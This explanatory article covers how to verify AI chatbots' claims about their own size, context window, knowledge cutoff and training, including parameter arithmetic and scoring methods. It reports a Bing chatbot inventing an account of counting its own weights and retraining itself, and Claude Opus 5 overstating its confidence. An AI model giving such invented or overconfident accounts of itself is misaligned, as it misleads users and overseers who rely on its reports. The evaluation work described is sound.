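# Checking what AI models say about their own size, context window and training

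## What models are asked about themselves and where their answers come from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, usually a word or part of one. Such models run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often ask these chatbots which version they are, how large they are, how much text they can take in and how their developers trained them. The text a model writes about its own name, version, size, limits or training is its *self-description*, which can be wrong even when it is fluent and specific.

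Microsoft's Bing chatbot once told a user that its neural network contained billions of parameters. When the user asked how it knew, it replied that it could count them, and that it had queried the "shape" attribute of its matrices in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The user asked whether the knowledge came from training data or from the query. The chatbot answered that it came from both, and that the query had let it test and refine what it had learned in training. It also said it had retrained itself after a user corrected its belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The chatbot almost certainly invented the story about counting its parameters, though "billions" was almost certainly right, since language models of that class generally have billions of parameters.

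### The terms

A model's *parameter count* is the number of numerical weights it learned in training. The size of a downloaded model gives a rough idea of this count. In a note on a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the software developer Simon Willison relayed that the file for Meta's Llama 70B is 140 gigabytes because each of its 70 billion parameters takes up two bytes.

*Architecture* means how those weights are arranged, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how one layer feeds the next. Two models with the same number of weights can have different architectures. Some architectures route each token to a few of many sub-networks, so only some of the weights, the *active parameters*, process it. For such a model, "how large are you?" has two correct answers, the total number of parameters and the number of active parameters.

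The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the text the model learned from. If someone pastes in a lease and asks twenty questions about it, the lease, the questions, the replies and any hidden instructions all count toward this limit. Most current Claude models have a context window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000.

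Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. From thousands of recipes, for example, it learns that "degrees" tends to follow "preheat the oven to 180". Given a question about descaling a kettle, a model that has only been pretrained might continue with more questions, as a forum page would. The later stages, called *post-training*, turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers. One common post-training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare replies, such as two drafts of an apology to a landlord, and mark the better one. The developer derives a reward from these preferences and trains the model to produce replies that get a higher reward.

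A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training text covers little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in May cannot name the winner of a tournament in July unless it is given the result. A developer can give two different cutoffs for the same model. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noticed that Anthropic's comparison table listed a training-data cutoff of March 2025 for two models, while their system prompt put their "reliable" cutoff at the end of January. He guessed that the earlier date kept the models from answering confidently about months that their training text only partly covered.

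That supplied text was a *system prompt*, which the developer or operator places before the user's first message and which the user usually doesn't see. It is much like a note a shop manager leaves for a new employee, giving the date and what is in stock.

### Four places an answer can come from

A model's training data contains a lot of writing about earlier models. Willison (2023) observed in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself* that in March 2023 ChatGPT could answer fairly detailed questions about GPT-3, because people had discussed GPT-3 in public before ChatGPT's training data ended. A model can use such text to answer general questions, such as what RLHF is, and questions about models that were already public. But the text stops at the training cutoff, before the model's own release, so the most closely related model it covers is usually the predecessor. For example, Anthropic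 released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its specification page, *Claude Fable 5*. The training data of its successor, Fable 5.1, runs to June 2026, so it could include a few weeks of writing about Fable 5 but none about the release of Fable 5.1.

In post-training, a developer can add examples in which a user asks "who are you?" and the assistant gives the right name. This would explain what happened when Willison asked Claude Opus 4 what model it was through Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to call the model, where the system prompt of the Claude apps does not apply. The model gave its name as Claude and its developer as Anthropic, but no version. The app's prompt supplies the version, so the name and developer probably came from training. This is not certain, because a developer can also add hidden text to API requests. When Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*,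 asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt of his own, it gave the correct one. Training examples can teach a model whatever facts about itself the developer includes, most often its name and developer. What the model learns from them stays the same until the developer trains it again, even if the product line changes.

A system prompt is much easier to revise. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies up-to-date information such as the company's current models and products. The 24 July 2026 version of the Opus 5 prompt, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists the most recent public models as Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The 9 November version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release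 notes* date the launch of Fable 5.2 to the same day. Without the revision, Opus 5's list of current models would have been more than three months old.

Both versions also contain a notice about events of June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with export controls. Opus 5's cutoff is the end of May, and according to the notice, the model's only information about these events comes from that text. A prompt can also help when the model changes partway through a conversation. Users can switch models between messages, and Anthropic redirects some requests for its Fable models to Opus 5, so an earlier message with a different model name may have been correct.

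The July prompt gives Opus 5 its name and cutoff but not its parameter count or context window, so it cannot settle questions about those. The checker may not see the whole prompt either, because Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. The model recited rules that were absent from the published prompt and attributed them to other blocks of text in its context. That explanation was also a self-description, but it is more credible than Bing's account of counting matrices, because a model does process the text in its context and Anthropic confirms that it uses unpublished versions.

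The remaining source is a search or documentation tool, which fetches a page during the conversation. The system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, directs it to an index of its documentation, from which it fetches the relevant pages when users ask about its features. Willison praised this arrangement in October 2025 and wished that ChatGPT and the Claude app had it too. Such a tool can settle any figure that the developer has published, but no others, and its answer is as current as the page.

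A model that searches the web for facts about itself can also find the wrong page. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI, the developer of Grok, said that Grok 4 had no surname, searched the internet when users asked for one, and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The company then changed the system prompt to instruct the model not to rely on third-party pages about its identity and to use its existing knowledge instead. That rule is reasonable for a surname, but for a context window it would steer the model away from the best evidence unless it made an exception for the developer's own documentation.

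### Why running a model does not give it a readout of itself

To produce a reply, the serving software converts the conversation into tokens and passes them through the layers of the network, which return a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Every step uses the weights, but nothing in the process counts them. The software reads the number and size of the layers from a configuration file when it loads the model, but it does not normally add that file to the conversation. Similarly, a person thinks with roughly 86 billion neurons but has to learn that figure from a book.

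A program outside the network can do what Bing's chatbot claimed to have done. Anyone who has the weights can write a few lines of PyTorch that print the shape of each matrix and add up the parameters. The chatbot would have needed a tool for running code and access to its weights, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Microsoft had given it either.

The network also can't observe the limit of its context window. When a prompt is too long, Anthropic's API returns an error to the program that sent it. When a reply by one of the newer Claude models reaches the limit, the API cuts it off and reports the reason to the calling program. The model doesn't learn from either event how many tokens it can take. A developer can write the number into the prompt, as Anthropic does with token budgets for some Claude models, though not for Opus 5.

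A model's success at describing its own behaviour is poor evidence that it can report its own size. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reviews studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than chance, or accurately described habits that fine-tuning had given them, and concludes that self-reports are more than confabulation. These studies concern states and behaviour, such as whether a model would give a flattering answer. The same computation produces both the behaviour and the report, so the two can plausibly be connected. It is much harder to see how the total number of weights would leave a comparable trace in that computation.

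A first-person answer reads like a report because, among people, it usually is one. When someone says "I have a headache", listeners assume the speaker has access to a fact that they don't. A chatbot uses the same grammar whatever the source of its answer. Willison asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" setting, a term from what appeared to be a leaked hidden prompt. GPT-5 answered "about 3/10", and the prompt set the value at 3. If the leak was accurate, which Willison suspected but could not confirm, GPT-5 was restating text in its context. Bing's remark about PyTorch took the same form, but no one has found any such text that it was restating.

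A detailed answer can make a model seem to know its own architecture. In *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, Khadangi (2026) ran 60 sessions with six leading models, asking each what architecture it would prefer, then for the mechanisms, then for a complete diagram. The replies became more technical with each request, and a few came to resemble internal engineering documents, although the models gained no new information about their own construction. The study shows that a model can produce layer counts and equations on request from published research alone. It does not measure how often models misstate their real architectures, because Khadangi asked for preferred designs. Khadangi distinguishes the deployed architecture, the public evidence about it and the model's narrative. A checker needs to do the same, because a longer narrative adds nothing to the evidence.

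### Confabulation, lying and outdated answers

A *confabulation* is a specific, plausible answer that a model gives without knowing the fact and without intending to deceive. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented recollections and believe them. Applied to a language model, the word does not imply that the model believes the answer or that the answer is false. A model that correctly guesses its context window has still confabulated, and it may well give a different figure the next time.

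Lying means saying something one believes is untrue in order to mislead. Willison denied that Bard, Google's chatbot, was lying in this sense, because he thought it had no motive either to lie or to tell the truth. The distinction is less clear in newer models. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This misrepresents the model's confidence, which is worse than simply not knowing, but it does not by itself establish that the model meant to deceive. A reader cannot tell from a wrong parameter count alone whether a model lied, overstated its confidence or did not know the answer.

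An outdated answer used to be correct. If Opus 5 names Fable 5 as the newest model in its family because an old prompt lists it, editing the prompt fixes the error. A confabulated figure has no such source text to correct. The two are hard to tell apart when a model gives its predecessor's published context window as its own. This counts as a confabulation because the model had no knowledge of its own window, but it can look exactly like an outdated answer.

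### Willison's argument and what has changed

Willison described the general problem in March 2023, after a screenshot spread of Bard claiming that Google had trained it on Gmail. He argued that a language model continues text in a statistically likely way and has no mechanism for treating "how do you work?" differently from any other question. Its training text was written before the model existed, so it cannot describe the model. RLHF has also pushed the model towards replies that human raters find satisfactory. It is therefore likely to give realistic but misleading answers about the things users assume a chatbot must know.

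Willison's point about training text is slightly too strong, because a developer settles the size of a network before pretraining begins and could write the number into post-training examples. His argument does rule out that a model learned its own specifications from the public discussion that followed its release.

Even then, Willison acknowledged that models could get outside help. A short system prompt could give a model hints about its identity, and Bard could already search the web, though it still made the Gmail claim. Developers have since expanded both considerably. By May 2025 he was calling it "deeply sensible" to give a model facts about itself, though he still thought asking models about themselves was mostly a bad idea. In September 2026 he found that the prompt for Fable 5.1 gave the same cutoff as Anthropic's documentation, June 2026.

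So a chatbot can now give current facts about itself even if its training text is old, provided that someone has supplied them. A supplied fact still reaches the model as text and helps only with the questions it covers. Opus 5 could take its knowledge cutoff from the July prompt, but the prompt contained nothing about its parameter count.

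## Finding the correct figure to check an answer against

Checking a model's answer about its own size or context window requires a figure from outside the model. That figure should come from the developer if possible, and it must be for the exact version that gave the answer.

### Identifying the model and its specification

The checker needs the model's full version name, because the name on a chat page is often too vague. "Claude Sonnet", for example, covers several models. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens and Sonnet 4.6 has one of a million. An API usually returns the full name with each reply, in a field that the serving software, not the model, fills in. In a chat app, the model menu may show it. Users of a product that another company built on the model may have to ask that company.

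Even the full name can mislead if a third party hosts the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Output from 11 of the services differed statistically from that of Meta's weights. A host may have compressed the weights to save memory, which doesn't change the parameter count, or it may be running a different model. A host can also set a lower context limit than the model allows.

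Once the version is clear, the checker can look for a published specification. For an open-weight model, the best source for the architecture is the configuration file, because the software builds the network from it. Technical reports and model cards are the next best sources. For a closed model, the developer's documentation is usually the only source, and it changes over time, so it helps to record the date of the copy.

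Each field then needs its own label. A figure from the developer is *published*, and one the developer has withheld is *undisclosed*. If an outside researcher has estimated an undisclosed figure, the checker can add the estimate with its range and mark it *estimated*. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a published context window of one million tokens and an undisclosed parameter count, which Li estimates at 236 billion, with a range of 74 to 753 billion. The labels matter because undisclosed fields need to be scored differently from published ones. The training recipe also gets a label, since some developers publish theirs in detail and others publish very little.

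### Working out a parameter count from a configuration file

The model's configuration file is usually called config.json. Nearly all the weights are in matrices whose dimensions can be worked out from this file, so a reader can count most of them by multiplying each matrix's number of rows by its number of columns and adding up the results.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because it is a *dense* model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. It has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 layers. Its hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, is 4,096. Fine-tuned copies can have other dimensions, most often a larger vocabulary, so a checker should take these values from the file that came with the copy in use.

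Llama 3.1 8B first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. At the end of the network, an output matrix of the same size turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Some models use a single matrix for both jobs, but Llama 3.1 8B has "tie_word_embeddings" set to false, so both matrices count toward its parameter total.

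Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. It has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. The model's 32 attention heads, each 128 numbers wide, share only 8 key-value heads of the same width, so the key and value matrices are 4,096 by 1,024. Together, the four matrices contain 41,943,040 weights.

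The layer then passes its result through a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. This part has three matrices with dimensions of 4,096 and 14,336, totaling 176,160,768 weights. The model also has 65 lists of 4,096 weights that keep the numbers in a stable range, two in each layer and one at the end.

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output matrices | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
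| Attention | 32 × 41,943,040 | 1,342,177,280 |
| Feed-forward | 32 × 176,160,768 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Normalisation | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

The total is about 8.03 billion, so "8 billion" is a correct answer. It is easy to get 7.50 billion by mistake by counting the embedding matrix only once, or 8.84 billion by treating the key and value matrices as full-sized. The download size is a useful check because, at two bytes per weight, the files should total about 16 gigabytes.

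### Total and active parameters

Models with separate total and active parameter counts are *mixture-of-experts* models, which include many of the largest open-weight models. Most of their layers replace the single feed-forward network with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has about one trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Sixty of its 61 layers have 384 experts each, with about 44 million weights per expert, which comes to just over a trillion weights. For each token, the router selects only 8 of these experts per layer, and a ninth, shared expert processes every token. Nine experts in each of 60 layers have about 24 billion weights. The attention matrices, the embeddings and the one ordinary layer supply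 most of the remaining 8 billion.

An operator can use the total parameter count to work out how much memory the model needs, and the active count to roughly estimate the computation per token. If Kimi K2.5 gives its size as 32 billion parameters, the answer is incomplete because that is only its active count. A checker should ask which count the answer refers to before marking it wrong. For a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward term in the dense formula has to include every expert when calculating the total, but only the experts that process a token when calculating the active count.

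### What a context figure refers to

A single model can have several limits on length, and people use "context" loosely for all of them. Specifications normally give the *maximum context window*. In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic names fourteen models with the million-token window, among them Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The same limit can also be written as different figures. The configuration file of Llama 3.1 8B sets the maximum at 131,072 tokens, which Meta calls 128K, counting 1,024 tokens to the K.

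The *output limit* is the most a model can write in response to one request. For Anthropic's million-token models, it is 128,000 tokens. If one of these models gives 128,000 as its context window, it may be reporting its output limit instead. The context window includes both the prompt and the reply, so a prompt of 950,000 tokens leaves only 50,000 for the reply, even though the output limit is higher. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer counts toward both limits.

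A product or subscription plan can impose a lower limit than the API and can handle a full window differently. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text as new text comes in, so the model may lose the start of a conversation without the user seeing an error. A very long conversation does not prove that the window is large, because Anthropic's API can summarise the earlier parts and continue past the limit. Uploads have separate limits. A single request to a million-token model can include at most 600 images or PDF pages, and large files may exceed the permitted request size before they fill the window.

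None of these limits measures how well the model works with a long text. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". How soon this happens depends on the task, so there is no single "effective" window to look up.

Models can fail at a very simple task long before they fill their context window. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many items there were. They gradually lengthened the strings to find the point beyond which each model was usually wrong. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, which has a million-token window, reached 317. The median model failed after using 0.045% of its advertised window, and letting models reason before answering made no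 difference to the median result.

These results are consistent with the advertised figures, since a model with a million-token window does accept a million tokens. Dai and Fan were testing how well models keep track of a quantity that every item changes and no single item records. They chose counting as the simplest case. Because the items are identical, a model can't use them to mark its place. Three of the models handled loads up to several times their counting limit when they followed a chain of pointers instead, a task in which each step can be written down. The limit also varies with the symbols. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. So if a model gives its window as one million tokens and the documentation agrees, the answer is correct, even if the same model can't count 400 letters.

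### Estimating the size of a closed model

The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the models' parameter counts. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated them from the speed and price of the API, using assumptions about the company's hardware and costs. According to Li, these estimates can be off by a factor of two or more, because speed and price also depend on how the company groups requests and whether it compresses the weights.

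Li's own method estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it knows, since a model that knows more of them must be larger, other things being equal. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it in its weights. In experiments that Li cites, language models could store about 2 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so each such fact needs roughly 2.5 to 4.5 parameters.

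To measure this, Li put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field, along with a paper or a co-author. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered by strength, answer it correctly. For example, a question is in the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not.

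A model's accuracy, *A*, is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. In the current version of the paper, Li measured it for 93 open-weight models with known parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, and fitted a straight line:

*A* = α · log₁₀(*N*) + β

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, and α and β are constants that the fit determines. The value of α is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. For a closed model, Li measures *A* and solves for the size:

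*N* = 10^((*A* − β)/α)

Because accuracy appears in the exponent, small differences in score turn into large differences in size. Five extra percentage points roughly double the estimate.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. The method estimated NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

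The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran the code and published a critique, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They found two problems that substantially changed the result.

One was in the scoring, which subtracted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. Small models guess a lot, so their scores in the harder tiers should have been negative. According to the paper, negative tier scores stayed negative, but the code set them to zero. This raised scores from about −0.39 to 0.05 for models with under a billion parameters, but by only about 0.06 for models with over 500 billion. The fitted line became flatter, so each extra point of accuracy corresponded to a bigger jump in size, and the estimates for the strongest models grew the most.

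The questions were the other problem. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 of the 345 about researchers, because more than one well-cited person had the same name. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have one too.

When they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They think the drop shows that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices to give reliable figures for the largest closed models, so they do not offer the new figure as a confident estimate. They still accept the basic idea, and they found that knowledge of rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of size among open models, however they scored it.

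Li responded by revising the paper. Wrong answers no longer lose points, so there are no negative scores to raise, and an automated check removed 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion), which is half the original figure and three times the critics' corrected one.

The revised method still has other weaknesses. It now scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model that often refuses looks smaller than it is. With extended reasoning turned off, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals in the later model and treats such estimates as lower bounds. Only two calibration points lie at about a trillion parameters or more, so an estimate of several trillion extrapolates the fitted line beyond the models used to calibrate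 it.

For mixture-of-experts models, the estimates are closer to the total parameter count than to the active count. Among the 41 such models in Li's data, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly an artefact, because the active counts fall within a narrow range, but they agree that the total is the better guide.

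Suppose GPT-5.5's answer is two trillion parameters. That is less than half of Li's current estimate, but it lies within the 90% range and is not far from the critics' figure, so a checker could not call it wrong. The checker could not confirm it either, because three trillion or ten trillion would also fit the range. An answer of 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, would fall far below the range and could reasonably be called implausible. But the range assumes that GPT-5.5 stores facts about as efficiently as the open models and is about as likely to state the facts it has stored. Li's errors on Nemotron and Llama 4 Scout show how far a single model can depart from the line. Unless OpenAI publishes the parameter count or other evidence narrows the range, a specific answer can't be marked correct or incorrect.

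### Errors in secondary tables

Tables in research papers are a convenient source of specifications for many models, but mistakes in them can easily go uncorrected because such tables often sit in an appendix and have little bearing on the paper's results.

In August 2025, *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. An appendix lists each model's context length and gives one million tokens for "Claude 4 Opus", which Anthropic calls Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation points to 200,000 tokens instead. It lists the models with a million-token window and says all others have a 200,000-token window, and the earliest Opus model on the list is Opus 4.6.

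That documentation dates from more than a year after Godoy's tests, and a developer can change a limit in that time, for instance by withdrawing a longer window it had offered on trial. An older page, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, gives a total capacity of 200,000 tokens. The newest model it names is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models, so it shows what was normal shortly before Opus 4 but does not cover Opus 4 itself. Given both pages, the one-million entry is very probably an error. To be certain, a checker would need an archived copy of Anthropic's model comparison table from August 2025.

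Godoy's table also defines context length as the maximum input, whereas Anthropic's figure includes the reply, so the two would measure slightly different things even if the numbers matched. The mistake hardly matters for the exam results, because a multiple-choice question takes up a tiny part of either window. But if Opus 4 gave its window as 200,000 tokens, someone checking against the table would mark a probably correct answer as wrong.

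## Asking the model and scoring its answers

Once the checker has a published figure, or knows that there isn't one, they question the model more than once, because a chatbot can give the right context window in one conversation and a different one in the next.

### Where and how to ask

The checker asks the same question in three settings. The first is the developer's API with no system prompt or tools, where the answers come mostly from training. The second is the consumer app with web search off, which adds the app's system prompt. The third is the app with search on, which adds any pages the model finds. If a model gets its knowledge cutoff wrong through the API but right in the app with search off, the app's prompt probably supplied the date, assuming both run the same version. It helps to keep a copy of any system prompt the developer publishes. With search on, the checker should save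 the pages the model cites.

Each question should start a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 90% of questions about model identity correctly when nothing came before the question, but only 63% after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on general facts fell much less, from 99% to 95%.

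Small changes in wording can also change the answer. For parameter count, a checker could use "How many parameters do you have?", "What size of model are you?" and "State your parameter count as a number", plus one version in another language, since Chinese text, for example, may cover different models from English text. Asking each version five times gives 20 answers per setting. Most APIs have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time a question is repeated, so the default setting is a better guide to what ordinary users see.

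A leading question shows whether the model will accept a false figure. In new conversations, the checker might ask a model with 32 billion parameters, "You have 175 billion parameters, don't you?" and count how often it agrees. The checker leaves these answers out of the main tally because the question supplied the number.

After an ordinary answer, the checker can ask "How do you know?" The reply is another self-description that the model may invent, as Bing's chatbot almost certainly did when it described counting its matrices. The reply helps only if it mentions something the checker can look up, such as a documentation page or a line in the system prompt.

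### Sorting the answers

An answer is *correct* if it matches the published figure, allowing for rounding. A tolerance of 5% works for most figures. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper about database queries, lists model specifications as of 5 October 2026. It gives 32.8 billion parameters for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, so both "32.8 billion" and the "32 billion" in the model's name would pass. Some questions have two correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a context window of 32,768 tokens by default and up to 131,072 with YaRN, a method for extending it. The checker should accept either figure unless the question specifies the setup.

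Some incorrect answers are scored as *another model's figure*. If Qwen3-32B gives its size as 175 billion parameters, for example, it has given the size of GPT-3. There are so many models that almost any round number matches one of them, so the checker should list the likely candidates before the test. The list might include the model's predecessors, other models in its family and a few famous ones. An incorrect figure that matches nothing on the list is scored as *wrong*.

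A reply counts as an *abstention* only if it states that the model does not know and gives no figure. A disclaimer followed by a number does not count. In Khadangi's study of architecture descriptions, many replies began with strong caveats and then gave exact dimensions, which readers may remember better than the caveats.

The remaining class is a *specific answer about an undisclosed field*. For example, if GPT-5.5 answers that it has two trillion parameters, the checker records that it gave a number but does not mark it right or wrong, because OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count. If GPT-5.5 replies that the count is undisclosed and then cites an outside estimate, the checker should record this separately, because the model has not claimed to know its own size. OpenAI does publish the model's context window, 1,050,000 tokens, so the checker scores answers about it as usual.

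Scoring also needs a rule for hedged answers. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their name, developer and country of origin, and used another model to judge the replies. They separated flat claims to be a different model from guesses and role play. MiniMax-M2.5 misidentified itself outright in 82% of conversations, or 96% counting hedged answers. Krishna and Jain wrote their prompts to draw out wrong identities, so these rates do not show how often the model would misidentify itself in ordinary use, but the gap between them shows how much the rule matters. If the checker marks every figure as hedged or unhedged, readers can apply their own rule.

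### Measuring how far off a figure is

If answers are scored only as right or wrong, 40 billion and 4 trillion are equally wrong for a model with 32.8 billion parameters. Scoring the size of the error can separate them, but simply subtracting the true count from the answer works badly because parameter counts range from under a billion to more than a trillion. An error of 8 billion is about as large as Llama 3.1 8B itself but less than 1% of the size of Kimi K2.5.

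A ratio avoids this problem. The checker divides the larger of the stated and true figures by the smaller:

error factor = max(stated / true, true / stated)

An exact answer has an error factor of 1, and an answer double or half the true figure has a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, the error is |log₁₀(stated) − log₁₀(true)|, which is about 0.3 for a factor of 2 and 1 for a factor of 10. This scale is useful for averaging because it gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor.

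The same measure can be used for answers about context windows, but these come in so few standard sizes that the share of correct answers is usually more informative. For knowledge cutoffs, the difference in months between the stated and actual dates is enough.

The answers in this example are invented and are not evidence of how Qwen3-32B responds. Suppose a checker lists GPT-3 and Qwen2.5-72B as models whose parameter counts Qwen3-32B might give as its own, then asks it for its parameter count 20 times through an API.

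| Invented answer | Samples | Class | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 or 32.8 billion | 6 | Correct | 1.0 |
| 72 billion | 4 | Another model's figure | 2.2 |
| 175 billion | 2 | Another model's figure | 5.3 |
| 100 billion | 3 | Wrong | 3.0 |
| 10 billion | 1 | Wrong | 3.3 |
| No figure | 4 | Abstention | – |

The model is correct in 30% of the samples, gives another model's figure in 30%, is wrong in 20% and abstains in 20%. No answers fall in the class for undisclosed fields because Alibaba publishes the model's size. The sixteen answers that contain a figure are off by a median factor of 2.2.

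Measuring the errors by subtraction instead would give an average of about 42 billion parameters, and the two answers of 175 billion would account for more than two fifths of the total error. Subtraction would also rank 10 billion as a better answer than 72 billion, even though 10 billion is off by a larger factor.

An outsider can estimate a model's size by asking it about obscure facts, such as when little-known museums opened. Li estimated the sizes of open models from how well they answered questions about obscure facts, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. In the invented example, only 6 of the 16 figures the model gave are that close, so a checker would learn more about its size from questions about obscure facts than from asking it directly.

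Twenty samples give only rough percentages. With 6 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying rate runs from about 15% to 52%, so a modest difference between the API and the app could easily be due to chance. The checker should also report the classes separately. Combining them into one score means deciding how much to penalize an abstention, and the dispute over Li's method showed how much scoring choices can change a result.

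### Why consistent answers do not show knowledge

Repeated sampling only measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can give a wrong answer just as consistently as a right one. Even if all 20 answers had been 72 billion, which might have suggested that the model knew its size, the figure could still have been wrong.

An early experiment measured how often this happens with ordinary facts. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages. They worded each question in 32 slightly different ways, for instance by replacing "date" with "day". They tested seven models, two of them in two versions, and turned randomness down as far as each model allowed, so that differences between answers came from the wording. Their measure of consistency was the probability that two answers picked at random would match:

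*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that give date *i*. If half the answers give one date and half give another, *H* is 0.5.

The July 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, with an average consistency of 70.5% and 54.4% of its answers correct. When it gave the same birth date for a person in all 32 answers, that date was correct 90.8% of the time, so consistency was good evidence that GPT-4 was right. Consistency was almost worthless as evidence for Falcon-7B, a weaker model, which gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about one of them. All the models answered more consistently about famous people, whose birth dates probably appear more often in training text. A new model's parameter count is more like an obscure person's birth date, since little or no text about it exists before the model's training ends.

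Jacomy and Borra also designed a version for the classroom. In April 2024, they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for the birth date of a little-known rock singer. It gave various dates between 1977 and 1980, usually without any sign of doubt. When they asked whether it knew the date with certainty, it most often suggested that it did not know but gave a date anyway. Other times it said yes and gave a date, or declined to answer. They concluded that the models had no reliable self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of what they know. The models are now old, and this kind of self-knowledge is different from knowing their own specifications, but the result is a good reason to keep sampling repeatedly rather than just ask a model whether it is sure.

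A newer paper, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), suggests that using larger models does not solve the problem. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, a detector based on how much the answers vary scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

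Letting a model reason before it answers can make agreement between its answers even weaker evidence that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A checker should therefore record the reasoning setting and keep it the same throughout a test.

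Models' self-descriptions can be consistent because of how the question is framed, rather than because of anything about the models. In Khadangi's sessions, models from four companies kept proposing much the same architecture. When Khadangi removed part of the framing around the question, the proposals varied much more.

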